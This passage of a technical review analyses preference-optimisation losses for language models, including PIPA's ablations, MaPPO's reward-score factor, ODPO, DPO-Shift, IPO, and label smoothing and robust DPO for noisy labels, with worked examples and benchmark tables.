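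The step-level baselines also differ from the published methods. The original Step-DPO and Step-KTO generate extra data, but Li and colleagues used only their loss functions. When the original Step-KTO loss did not improve performance, they replaced it with their own variant. Two of the variant's four scores on paired data match KTO's to the second decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

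A more basic gap is that the table has no row for the models before preference training. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that for models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training gave virtually no improvement over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. They tested on general dialogue, so the finding may not carry over to maths, but it shows why the SFT scores are needed.

The scores of the two models as released matter just as much, because both had already been trained to solve maths problems. If a released model scores higher than the same model after PIPA, then fine-tuning on AlphaMath damaged it, and the table ranks methods by how much of that damage they repair or avoid. There is a hint of such damage in the Qwen results. Qwen2.5-Math is the newer model, but it scores below DeepSeekMath on GSM8K under every method except IPO. Three epochs of fine-tuning on solutions written by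 another family of models could well have made it worse. In that case, a developer who starts from the released model has no reason to expect PIPA's gains.

The paper went through peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

### Which part of PIPA helps?

The clearest ablation removes the value head by fixing $g$ at 0.5. With the DeepSeek model, unpaired data and step labels, this lowered PIPA-M's accuracy from 78.24% to 73.54% on GSM8K and from 51.82% to 47.92% on MATH. Without the value head, PIPA-M was less accurate on GSM8K than Step-KTO, which reached 76.81%.

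The gradient suggests why. When the policy is still close to the prior, $F_M$ is about $g$, and the downward push on an incorrect token is about $g/(1-g)$. This push is 9 if the solution so far looks promising ($g=0.9$), but only 0.11 if it already looks likely to fail ($g=0.1$). The value head therefore concentrates the penalty on the tokens where a promising solution goes wrong. With $g$ fixed at 0.5, the push starts out the same for every incorrect token.

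The prior seems to matter less. In theory, PIPA-M's prior should describe all responses and PIPA-N's should describe bad ones, but for both, the main experiments use a model fine-tuned on correct solutions. Li and colleagues also trained priors that match the theory, one on correct and incorrect solutions together and one on incorrect solutions only.

| | GSM8K, SFT prior | GSM8K, matched prior | MATH, SFT prior | MATH, matched prior |
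|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA-M | 78.24 | 77.86 | 51.82 | 50.60 |
| PIPA-N | 79.98 | 79.83 | 52.78 | 50.84 |

All four scores fell slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that three epochs were too few to learn these distributions accurately. That is possible, but if the gains came from using correct prior information, a prior closer to the theory should have helped at least a little. It seems more likely that PIPA works because of how its loss weights tokens, and that the frozen model mainly serves as a baseline for measuring change.

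The effect of adding a separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss fits this reading. The term raised KTO's score on MATH from 46.72% to 47.96% but lowered PIPA-M's from 50.82% to 50.12%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to PIPA's theoretical grounding. A simpler explanation is that PIPA-M's loss already includes SFT on correct tokens, so the extra term only doubles the weight of that part.

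Step labels made a smaller difference. In the main experiments, all steps in a correct answer count as correct, and a step in an incorrect answer counts as correct only if its rating is at least 0.5. On MATH, PIPA was more accurate with step labels than with answer labels in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On GSM8K, it was less accurate with step labels in five of eight. Li and colleagues suggest that detailed labels are more useful on harder problems. A threshold in the middle of the range worked best on MATH, presumably because steps that lead nowhere count as correct when the threshold is low, and sound steps count as incorrect when it is high.

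Under DPO with one label per answer, the log-ratio of correct solutions fell during training, which is called likelihood displacement. It rose under Step-DPO, which uses step labels to avoid sending any gradient through the correct steps of an incorrect answer. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often share their opening steps, so training against a whole incorrect solution can make the correct one less likely too. But Step-DPO's accuracy was within about one point of DPO's in all four comparisons, so stopping displacement did little for accuracy here.

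## How does MaPPO use reward scores as prior knowledge, and does it help?

A preference label records which response was preferred but not by how much. DPO therefore starts out pushing down every rejected response equally hard, whether it was terrible or nearly as good as the chosen one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to correct this with maximum a posteriori preference optimisation (MaPPO), which uses a reward model's scores for the two responses. When the scores are close, MaPPO pushes the rejected response down less.

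### The loss

Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the reward model's scores of the chosen and rejected responses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta=s_w-s_l$ for the *score gap*. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards, which are $\beta$ times the log-ratios. The first fraction below is the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the label. MaPPO multiplies it by the second, which is meant to be the prior:

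$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}\times\frac{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}{e^{r_w}+e^{\delta r_l}}=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{\delta r_l}}=\sigma(r_w-\delta\, r_l).$$

Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the data gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w)-\delta\,\beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The only change from DPO is the factor $\delta$ on the rejected response's implicit reward. With $u=r_w-\delta r_l$, the gradient for one pair is

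$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The loss is the DPO loss when $\delta=1$. When $\delta=0$, it no longer depends on the rejected response and becomes a form of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as that response's log-ratio rises.

If both implicit rewards fall by the same amount, DPO's loss stays the same, but MaPPO's rises by up to $(1-\delta)$ times that amount. MaPPO therefore resists likelihood displacement, most strongly on near ties. Because equal shifts in the two rewards change MaPPO's loss, the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO's derivation, no longer cancels. MaPPO's loss omits it, which is equivalent to choosing the one version of the reward for which $Z(x)=1$.

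### A near tie in numbers

Lan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt about a printer. The reward model scores the chosen answer 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91, so both are good and the score gap is 0.04. The reference model is the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, and $\beta=0.1$.

| | Log-probability before DPO | After DPO | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (score 0.95) | −14.3 | −121.5 | −107.2 |
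| Rejected (score 0.91) | −43.4 | −443.2 | −399.8 |

DPO's margin is $0.1\times(-107.2+399.8)=29.3$, so its loss on this pair is practically zero. Yet the policy now writes the chosen answer about $10^{47}$ times less often than before. MaPPO's score for the same policy is

$$u=0.1\times(-107.2)-0.04\times0.1\times(-399.8)=-10.7+1.6=-9.1,$$

which gives a loss of 9.1. If the chosen answer had kept its original probability and the rejected one had fallen by 292.6 nats, DPO's margin would be the same, but MaPPO's loss would be only 0.27.

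Training on this pair alone could hardly have brought DPO to this state, because the gradient weight is already below 0.0001 at a margin of 10. Updates from other pairs must have lowered the probabilities of both answers through the shared network. Under MaPPO, this pair would have pushed the chosen answer's probability back up with nearly full weight.

Another example shows what such a policy may write instead. Two correct solutions to a short algebra problem scored 0.93 and 0.90 before preference training. After DPO, the lower-scoring of two new solutions had a long, rambling, barely grammatical set-up and scored 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the lower-scoring solution after MaPPO. This is a single hand-picked prompt, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

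### Is the factor a prior?

A prior on rewards is a probability distribution over reward functions that one could specify before seeing any labels. MaPPO's factor depends on which response was chosen and which was rejected, so one can't specify it until the labels are known. Each labelled pair also adds its own factor, so the supposed prior grows with the data and its influence does not fade as more data arrives.

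The factor is also not normalised. If both implicit rewards are 1 and the score gap is 0.1, it equals $2e/(e+e^{0.1})=1.42$. A density can exceed 1, but it must have a finite integral, and this factor does not. With the same score gap and the chosen response's reward at 0, the factor rises from 1 when the rejected response's reward is 0 to 56 when that reward is 5, and it keeps growing. Multiplying by the factor also makes the likelihood invalid. In the first example, MaPPO gives the label a probability of 71%. If the other response had won, the score gap would have been −0.1 and the probability 75%, so the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 146%.

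In the experiments, Lan and colleagues generate eight responses to each prompt, then label the one the reward model scores highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The score gap comes from the same scores, so the labels add no information. MaPPO uses the size of the score difference, whereas DPO uses only its sign. If people had labelled the pairs instead, some labels would contradict the scores. The gap would be negative for those pairs, and the loss as written would push up the probability of the rejected response as well as the chosen one.

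Lan and colleagues reply that experts usually construct priors from domain knowledge, and that other forms are allowed but would make the loss less clean. They also argue that changing the prior is equivalent to changing the reward model, so testing several reward models would also test several priors. Their proof has two parts. First, any prior that only replaces $\delta$ with another coefficient gives the MaPPO loss with that coefficient, which is true by definition. Second, if the new coefficient has the form $T(s_w)-T(s_l)$ for some function $T$, it is the score gap of a reward model whose scores are $T(s)$.

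The algebra is correct, but it covers only priors that act through this one coefficient. A prior that keeps margins finite would need a different loss. The second part doesn't cover even a constant coefficient, because for three scores $a>b>c$, $T(a)-T(c)$ would have to equal both the constant and twice the constant. The proof also assumes that the original factor is a prior, which is the point in dispute.

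Unlike the Beta prior in the coin example, MaPPO does not make the estimate finite. Whenever $\delta>0$, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the rejected response's log-ratio goes to minus infinity. At a gap of 0.04, the log-ratio has to fall 25 times as far as under DPO for the same effect. The log-probability ratio therefore need not be bounded at the optimum, contrary to what Lan and colleagues claim. They argue that the bracket in the gradient must be zero there, but the gradient can also vanish because the weight $\sigma(-u)$ goes to zero. Their argument would also imply a bounded gap for DPO, whose optimal gap on a single label is infinite. "Regulariser" is therefore a better word for the factor than "prior".

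MaPPO also requires a choice of how to scale the reward scores, which is easy to miss in the Bayesian description. The method is advertised as having no extra hyperparameters, but it needs scores between 0 and 1. In their tests of different reward models, Lan and colleagues get these by passing the raw scores through a logistic function.

| Raw scores | Chance of winning under Bradley–Terry | Scaled scores | Score gap |
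|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 5 and 3 | 88% | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.04 |

The reward model assigns the same probability to both preferences, but MaPPO treats the second as a near tie because both responses scored well. This may be sensible, since there is little reason to suppress a good answer. But it relies on the level of the raw scores, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine.

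### Effects on probabilities

Lan and colleagues tested whether MaPPO protects pairs with nearly equal scores. They grouped held-out pairs by score gap and measured how much training changed the log-probability per token. Both methods started from the same instruction-tuned model.

| Score gap | Average change in chosen, DPO | Average change in chosen, MaPPO | Share of chosen that fell, DPO | Share of chosen that fell, MaPPO |
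|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.183 | +0.030 | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.156 | −0.008 | 57.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.126 | −0.050 | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.091 | −0.085 | 6.5% | 4.5% |

This is good evidence that the loss behaves as its gradient suggests, and that DPO's displacement is concentrated on near ties. The last row is odd, though, because a few pairs still go badly wrong under MaPPO. Only 4.5% of chosen responses fell, but the average change was −0.085, so those that fell must have lost at least 1.9 nats per token on average, a severe drop for a long answer.

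The accompanying gradient measurement is less informative. At the initial policy, MaPPO's gradient on the rejected response was 94.4% smaller than DPO's for the smallest gaps and 23.5% smaller for the largest. If the initial policy is also the reference model, both losses have the same weight of 0.5, so the reduction is $1-\delta$ by definition.

### Benchmark results

The main experiments use seven instruction-tuned models: five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the offline version, the initial model generated all the responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. In the iterative version, training ran in three rounds, and the current policy generated new responses for each round. The table gives the offline results as percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard, and as a language model's ratings from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench.

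| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.71 | 19.35 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 7.29 | 7.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.16 | 26.68 | 29.2 | 35.1 | 8.02 | 8.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.01 | 38.24 | 45.5 | 59.2 | 8.56 | 8.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.84 | 44.92 | 52.3 | 59.1 | 8.46 | 8.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.32 | 51.68 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 8.47 | 8.90 |
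| Mistral-7B | 18.24 | 30.56 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 6.86 | 7.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.48 | 28.37 | 22.4 | 29.5 | 8.07 | 8.18 |

MaPPO scores higher in all 21 comparisons. The iterative version scores higher on AlpacaEval for every model and on Arena-Hard for all but Qwen2.5-3B. Its MT-Bench differences range from −0.09 to +0.67. The standard errors on AlpacaEval are between 1.0 and 1.7 points, so most of the gains are too large to be noise in the evaluation. These errors do not include variation between training runs.

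Longer answers do not explain the gains. With iterative MaPPO, Qwen2.5-7B's answers became slightly shorter on average, and its raw win rate rose about as much as its length-controlled win rate. MaPPO also needs no extra compute when a reward model has already ranked the responses, because it reuses the same scores.

Lan and colleagues also put the factor $\delta$ into three other losses and trained Qwen2.5-7B with them. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) leaves out the reference model and adds a fine-tuning term on the chosen response.

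| Loss | AlpacaEval, alone | AlpacaEval, with MaPPO | Arena-Hard, alone | Arena-Hard, with MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 25.15 | 32.75 | 64.2 | 69.5 |
| IPO | 27.76 | 28.84 | 53.0 | 64.4 |
| CPO | 32.94 | 33.71 | 47.6 | 54.1 |

IPO and CPO improve by about one point on AlpacaEval, which is within the noise, but their gains on Arena-Hard are substantial. MaPPO's factor changes the IPO loss considerably. At $\beta=0.1$, ordinary IPO aims for a gap of 5 nats between the two log-ratios. With MaPPO and a score gap of 0.04, the chosen response has to provide almost all of those 5 nats by itself. The ranking of methods also differs between the two benchmarks, since SimPO without MaPPO beats DPO with MaPPO on Arena-Hard (64.2 against 59.2) but loses heavily on AlpacaEval.

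Preference training sometimes damages other abilities, so Lan and colleagues ran six academic tests on two of the models. With offline training, MaPPO scored higher than DPO in all 12 comparisons, though often by less than a point. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-7B on the maths problems of GSM8K, where MaPPO avoided most of the drop that DPO caused. The model scored 81.7% before preference training, 71.3% after DPO and 80.1% after MaPPO.

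DPO's ten-point loss on grade-school maths raises a doubt about the baseline, because it suggests that DPO moved the model too far. A larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop might have prevented much of the loss. Lan and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at $5\times10^{-7}$ for both methods. MaPPO pushes down rejected responses less strongly, so its updates are gentler at the same settings, and that alone may explain some of its advantage.

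### Different reward models

The iterative experiments used four reward models, including a deliberately poor one, RM-Gemma-2B, which was sixth from the bottom of a public ranking. Each table cell gives iterative DPO's score, then MaPPO's.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (main experiments) | 33.80 → 39.10 | 46.9 → 61.6 | 29.47 → 32.68 | 25.6 → 31.0 |
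| ArmoRM | 28.79 → 31.56 | 48.3 → 52.0 | 12.69 → 16.69 | 8.1 → 16.4 |
| URM | 32.26 → 36.17 | 55.1 → 59.4 | 25.61 → 27.83 | 30.4 → 33.7 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 27.77 → 29.78 | 43.5 → 48.4 | 11.24 → 15.76 | 13.4 → 16.1 |

MaPPO helps every time, but the gain of 14.7 points on Arena-Hard looks exceptional. The same Qwen model gained 3.7 to 4.9 points with the other three reward models. Each reward model supplied both the labels and the score gaps, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the supposed prior's quality.

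### Direct comparisons

Most of these benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent. When GPT-4.1 compared the two trained Qwen2.5-7B models directly, it chose MaPPO's answer over DPO's 52.86% of the time, with a standard error of 1.74 points. That is 1.6 standard errors from an even split, so chance could explain it. MaPPO's results for the 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameter models were similar, between 52.7% and 53.7%, and each was slightly more than two standard errors from even. Because all four results favour MaPPO, it probably has a real but small advantage.

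The benchmarks suggest a larger difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 38.24% and 32.01% against the same opponent imply that the first model should beat the second 57% of the time, and the Arena-Hard scores imply 63%. The figures needn't match exactly, because the judges and probably the questions differed, and preferences between models need not follow Bradley–Terry. Still, anyone choosing between the two methods should expect users to notice a much smaller difference than the 13.7-point gap on Arena-Hard suggests.

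Human raters favoured MaPPO more clearly, on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts, give or take 3.0 points. But the raters were the paper's authors. Five of them judged each pair of answers, and the majority vote decided the result, which exaggerates small preferences. If each rater independently had a 55% chance of preferring MaPPO's answer, the majority would prefer it 59% of the time. Real raters tend to agree with one another, so the exaggeration is probably smaller, but it could explain part of the difference between the human and GPT-4.1 results.

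### DPO with an offset

Reward scores had entered DPO's loss before, in a simpler way. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\text{margin}-\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\alpha\,f(s_w-s_l).$$

The function $f$ increases with the score difference, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. At $\alpha=0$, ODPO is the same as DPO. The derivation of the loss adds independent Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The probability that the chosen response has the higher noisy reward is then exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, and the probability that it is higher by at least $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\text{margin}-\Delta)$. The loss therefore trains the policy to make a win by at least $\Delta$ likely, whereas DPO trains it to make a win by any amount likely.

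That account fits positive offsets, but Amini and colleagues mostly use $f=\log$ with $\alpha=1$, which makes the offset negative when the difference is below 1. For the printer pair, $\log 0.04=-3.2$, so the loss is already close to zero before training begins. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the two responses at the start of training, in multiples of $\beta$.

| | Gap 0.04, chosen up | Gap 0.04, rejected down | Gap 0.8, chosen up | Gap 0.8, rejected down |
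|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MaPPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ODPO, logarithmic offset | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a logarithmic offset, ODPO learns little from near ties, whereas MaPPO treats them as good examples to imitate. Because ODPO's loss still depends only on the margin, it does not directly stop both responses from losing probability. For example, its loss for the collapsed printer policy is as close to zero as DPO's.

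Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on three tasks. In the first, they steered GPT2-Large towards positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to label the pairs, set the offsets and judge the results. They ran each method with 14 values of $\beta$ and two random seeds, then found the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. ODPO produced every point on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500. In the second task, reducing toxic text from a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

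This pattern is expected if scores supply information that labels lack, because extra information matters most when data are scarce. The tests favour ODPO, though, because the classifier that sets the offsets also measures success on the first task. The ODPO experiments have the advantage of trade-off curves, which the MaPPO experiments lack. These curves show that ODPO did better than DPO at the same distance from the reference model.

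For the third task, summarising Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model, the offsets came from human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. A one-point difference gives an offset of $\log 1=0$, so ODPO treats such a pair as DPO does. In direct comparisons on 100 posts, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. The average, 53.6%, is close to MaPPO's advantage in its direct comparisons. With so few posts, only the 62% is clearly above an even split.

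Including an offset mattered more than its exact form. On the sentiment task, ODPO also outperformed DPO when the offset was the raw score difference or the difference between the logarithms of the scores. The logarithmic offset reached a positive-sentiment probability of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the raw difference reached it at about 1.

### The form of the loss or the extra information

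Unlike DPO, MaPPO uses the size of the score difference, and it also pushes less on rejected responses. Looking at methods that share only one of these features can help separate their effects.

*Reward-aware preference optimisation* (RPO), a form of reward distillation, uses the same scores differently. It trains the policy's implicit reward gap to match the reward model's gap multiplied by a scale constant (*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). On Qwen2.5-7B, Lan and colleagues found that offline RPO improved on DPO by only 0.75 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 6.23 and 13.7 for MaPPO. They conclude that how a loss uses the scores matters. That seems right, but RPO's result depends on the scale constant, which they do not give. In the iterative version, RPO reached 56.7 on Arena-Hard, closer to MaPPO's 61.6 than to DPO's 46.9.

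In *DPO-Shift*, by contrast, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a loss with MaPPO's form but no reward scores. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by the same factor for every pair. They trained two models on UltraFeedback after supervised fine-tuning and measured MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Factor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
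| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

A constant factor of 0.8 or 0.9 helps one model slightly and does not help the other, while 0.5 clearly hurts both. Yang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. For one training step, they show that a factor below 1 raises the chosen response's probability relative to DPO when the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions. They found this in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. But the margin between the responses is usually smaller, and if the factor is too small, the policy stops learning from the contrast between them.

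MaPPO does well even though its factors are often far below 0.5, which suggests that it matters which pairs get the small factors. If so, the score gaps contribute information. This inference is weaker because MaPPO trained on the model's own responses, while DPO-Shift trained on responses from other models. The gains with the poor reward model are also evidence against it, since the score gaps helped even when they were unreliable.

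Lan and colleagues do not report two control experiments that would largely settle whether the reward scores explain the improvement. One would shuffle the score gaps among the pairs, which keeps the same factors but removes the information about which pair each belongs to. The other would set every gap to zero, which amounts to weighted fine-tuning on the best of eight responses. This second control matters because the chosen responses in their data are already unusually good, so imitating them could account for a large part of the improvement.

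A comparison from outside the MaPPO paper gives some support to the idea that scores are useful, but less to MaPPO's way of using them. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose two other losses. The first, RDPO, adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective, which gives the ODPO loss with an offset proportional to the rating gap. This is the same as running DPO with $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta_1)$ as the reference model, where $\hat r$ is the rating and a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in it. The ratings therefore act as an offset whose influence never fades, as the reference model does.

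The second loss, ML-RDPO, is closer to what the name MaPPO promises. It treats the rating gap $\hat\delta$ as a noisy measurement of the true reward difference, with variance $V$:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(m-\hat\delta)^2}{2V},\qquad m=\text{margin}.$$

Viano and colleagues derive this loss from a joint likelihood of labels and ratings. Its second term, as a function of the margin, is also the negative logarithm of a normal prior centred on the rating gap, up to a constant. This prior keeps the estimated margin finite, and its influence fades as labels accumulate. With a rating gap of 2 and $V=1$, the estimated margin is 2.1 after one label and 2.7 after ten unanimous labels.

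Ratings should help most when one response is much better than the other, because labels then carry little information about the size of the gap. The existing guarantee for DPO reflects this, since the number of comparisons it requires grows with $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Viano and colleagues prove that sufficiently accurate ratings remove this exponential factor, and that the improved guarantee still holds when the ratings contain a limited amount of error.

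In Viano and colleagues' experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the reference model and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of MaPPO, RPO and DPO. They tuned the new setting in each of their own losses by trying five values on one of the three models. This gave their methods an advantage over MaPPO, which has no such setting to tune.

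## How can preference gaps be kept finite when labels are unanimous or wrong?

Ratings can keep a margin finite, but most preference datasets contain only labels, so developers have to change how the loss treats them. When the labels on a pair are unanimous, the margin that minimises DPO's loss is infinite and needs shrinking. Randomly wrong labels cancel some of the correct ones, which makes DPO's margins too small on average, so they need enlarging. Papers tend to describe both corrections as robustness to noise, but a loss that fixes one problem often makes the other worse.

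### A fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive identity preference optimisation (IPO) from a general objective. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the responses in the dataset, and $p(y\succ y')$ the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

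where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the solution is the same as that of RLHF and DPO. IPO replaces the log-odds with the bounded function $\Psi(p)=p$, which makes the reward of a response its average win rate $w(y)$ against responses from $\mu$. By the same algebra as for RLHF, the optimal policy satisfies

$$h(y)-h(y')=\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta},$$

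so no gap can exceed $1/\beta$.

Nobody needs to estimate the win rates, because a squared loss on individual labels has the same solution if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$. Each label enters the loss twice. With the chosen response first, the outcome is 1 and the target gap is $1/\beta$. With the rejected response first, the outcome is 0 and so is the target. Writing $g$ for $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$, the average of the two squared errors is

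$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(g-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+g^2\Big]=\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}.$$

The loss therefore pulls the gap on every labelled pair towards $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$. It would reduce a gap of 8 nats to 5, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. When labels conflict, the gap that minimises the loss is the average of the targets. If one response wins nine of ten comparisons, that gap is 4 nats, compared with 22 under DPO.

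IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption that differences between rewards can explain all preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce those majorities, but each response still has an average win rate. With plentiful labels on independently drawn pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit matches every response's average win rate, so DPO and IPO put the rewards in the same order and differ only in the spacing. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report a four-response example in which IPO favours a response that beats each rival 75% of the time, while DPO favours one that beats a single rival 99% of the time and usually loses to the others. But with evenly sampled comparisons, DPO should also favour the first response, because its average win rate is 69%, compared with 50% for the second.

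Jiang and colleagues object that IPO, like DPO, fails to control the KL divergence, because a common factor in the two responses' probabilities cancels in both losses. Suppose the reference model gives each of two compared responses almost 50% and a third response 0.001%. At $\beta=0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest when the first response is 148 ($e^5$) times as likely as the second. One policy that achieves this keeps the third response at 0.001% and has a KL divergence of about 0.65 nats. Another has the same loss but puts 99% of its probability on the third response and has a KL divergence of about 11 nats. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede the point in an appendix, and their proof that the solution is unique requires the data to cover every response that the reference model can produce. A language model's preference data never do, so a finite gap on the labelled pairs does not mean that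 the policy stays near the reference model.

### Label smoothing and pseudo-counts

Another way to keep the gap finite is to treat each label as slightly uncertain. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trace this version of DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, who called it conservative DPO (cDPO). Machine learning researchers know the technique as label smoothing. Write $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. With an assumed error rate $e$, the new loss is

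$$(1-e)\,L(m)+e\,L(-m).$$

This is the average DPO loss on a pair for which a share $1-e$ of the labels favour the chosen response. It is lowest when $\sigma(m)=1-e$, which gives a margin of $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, about 2.2 at $e=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$ that is still a gap of 22 nats, more than four times IPO's target. If the margin exceeds this value, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the margin.

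For a pair with one label, smoothing has the same effect as a prior on the preference probability. Suppose we add $a$ imaginary wins for each response, known as pseudo-counts. The chosen response then has $1+a$ wins out of $1+2a$, and setting this share equal to $1-e$ gives

$$a=\frac{e}{1-2e}.$$

Smoothing of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as adding 0.125 pseudo-counts to each side, or using a Beta(1.125, 1.125) prior. The Beta(2,2) prior in the coin example adds one pseudo-count to each side, which matches smoothing of one third.

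The equivalence does not hold when a pair has several labels, because smoothing applies to each label separately. The table shows the best margin for pairs whose labels all agree.

| Unanimous labels | DPO | IPO | Smoothing, e = 0.1 | Prior worth 0.125 counts per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

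The prior's influence shrinks as evidence accumulates, but the influence of smoothing and IPO does not. Under either method, a hundred annotators who agree produce the same margin as one. Developers who collect repeated labels would therefore lose information by smoothing them.

### Correcting for random errors

Smoothing includes an error rate, but it shrinks margins that wrong labels have already shrunk, so it doesn't correct for them. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and random errors flip 20% of the labels. The first response then wins 68% of the recorded comparisons ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$). DPO would learn 68%, and cDPO with the correct error rate would learn 61%.

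Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the loss of the flipped label instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(m)-e\,L(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

At $e=0.2$ the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Let $m$ be the margin in the direction of the true label. The dataset shows that label 80% of the time and the opposite one 20% of the time, so the expected loss is

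$$0.8\,\big[1.33\,L(m)-0.33\,L(-m)\big]+0.2\,\big[1.33\,L(-m)-0.33\,L(m)\big]=L(m).$$

On average, the errors cancel and leave the DPO loss on clean labels.

Another, more traditional correction uses the negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels, $-\log[(1-e)\,\sigma(m)+e\,\sigma(-m)]$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it. They reject both losses because neither has the same expected value as the clean DPO loss. This is a weak objection to the noisy-label likelihood, because its minimum is still in the right place when labels are plentiful.

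| Loss with e = 0.2 | Learned preference, many labels (truth: 80%) | Best margin, many labels | Best margin, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% | 0.75 | infinite |
| cDPO | 61% | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 80% | 1.39 | infinite |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 80% | 1.39 | infinite |

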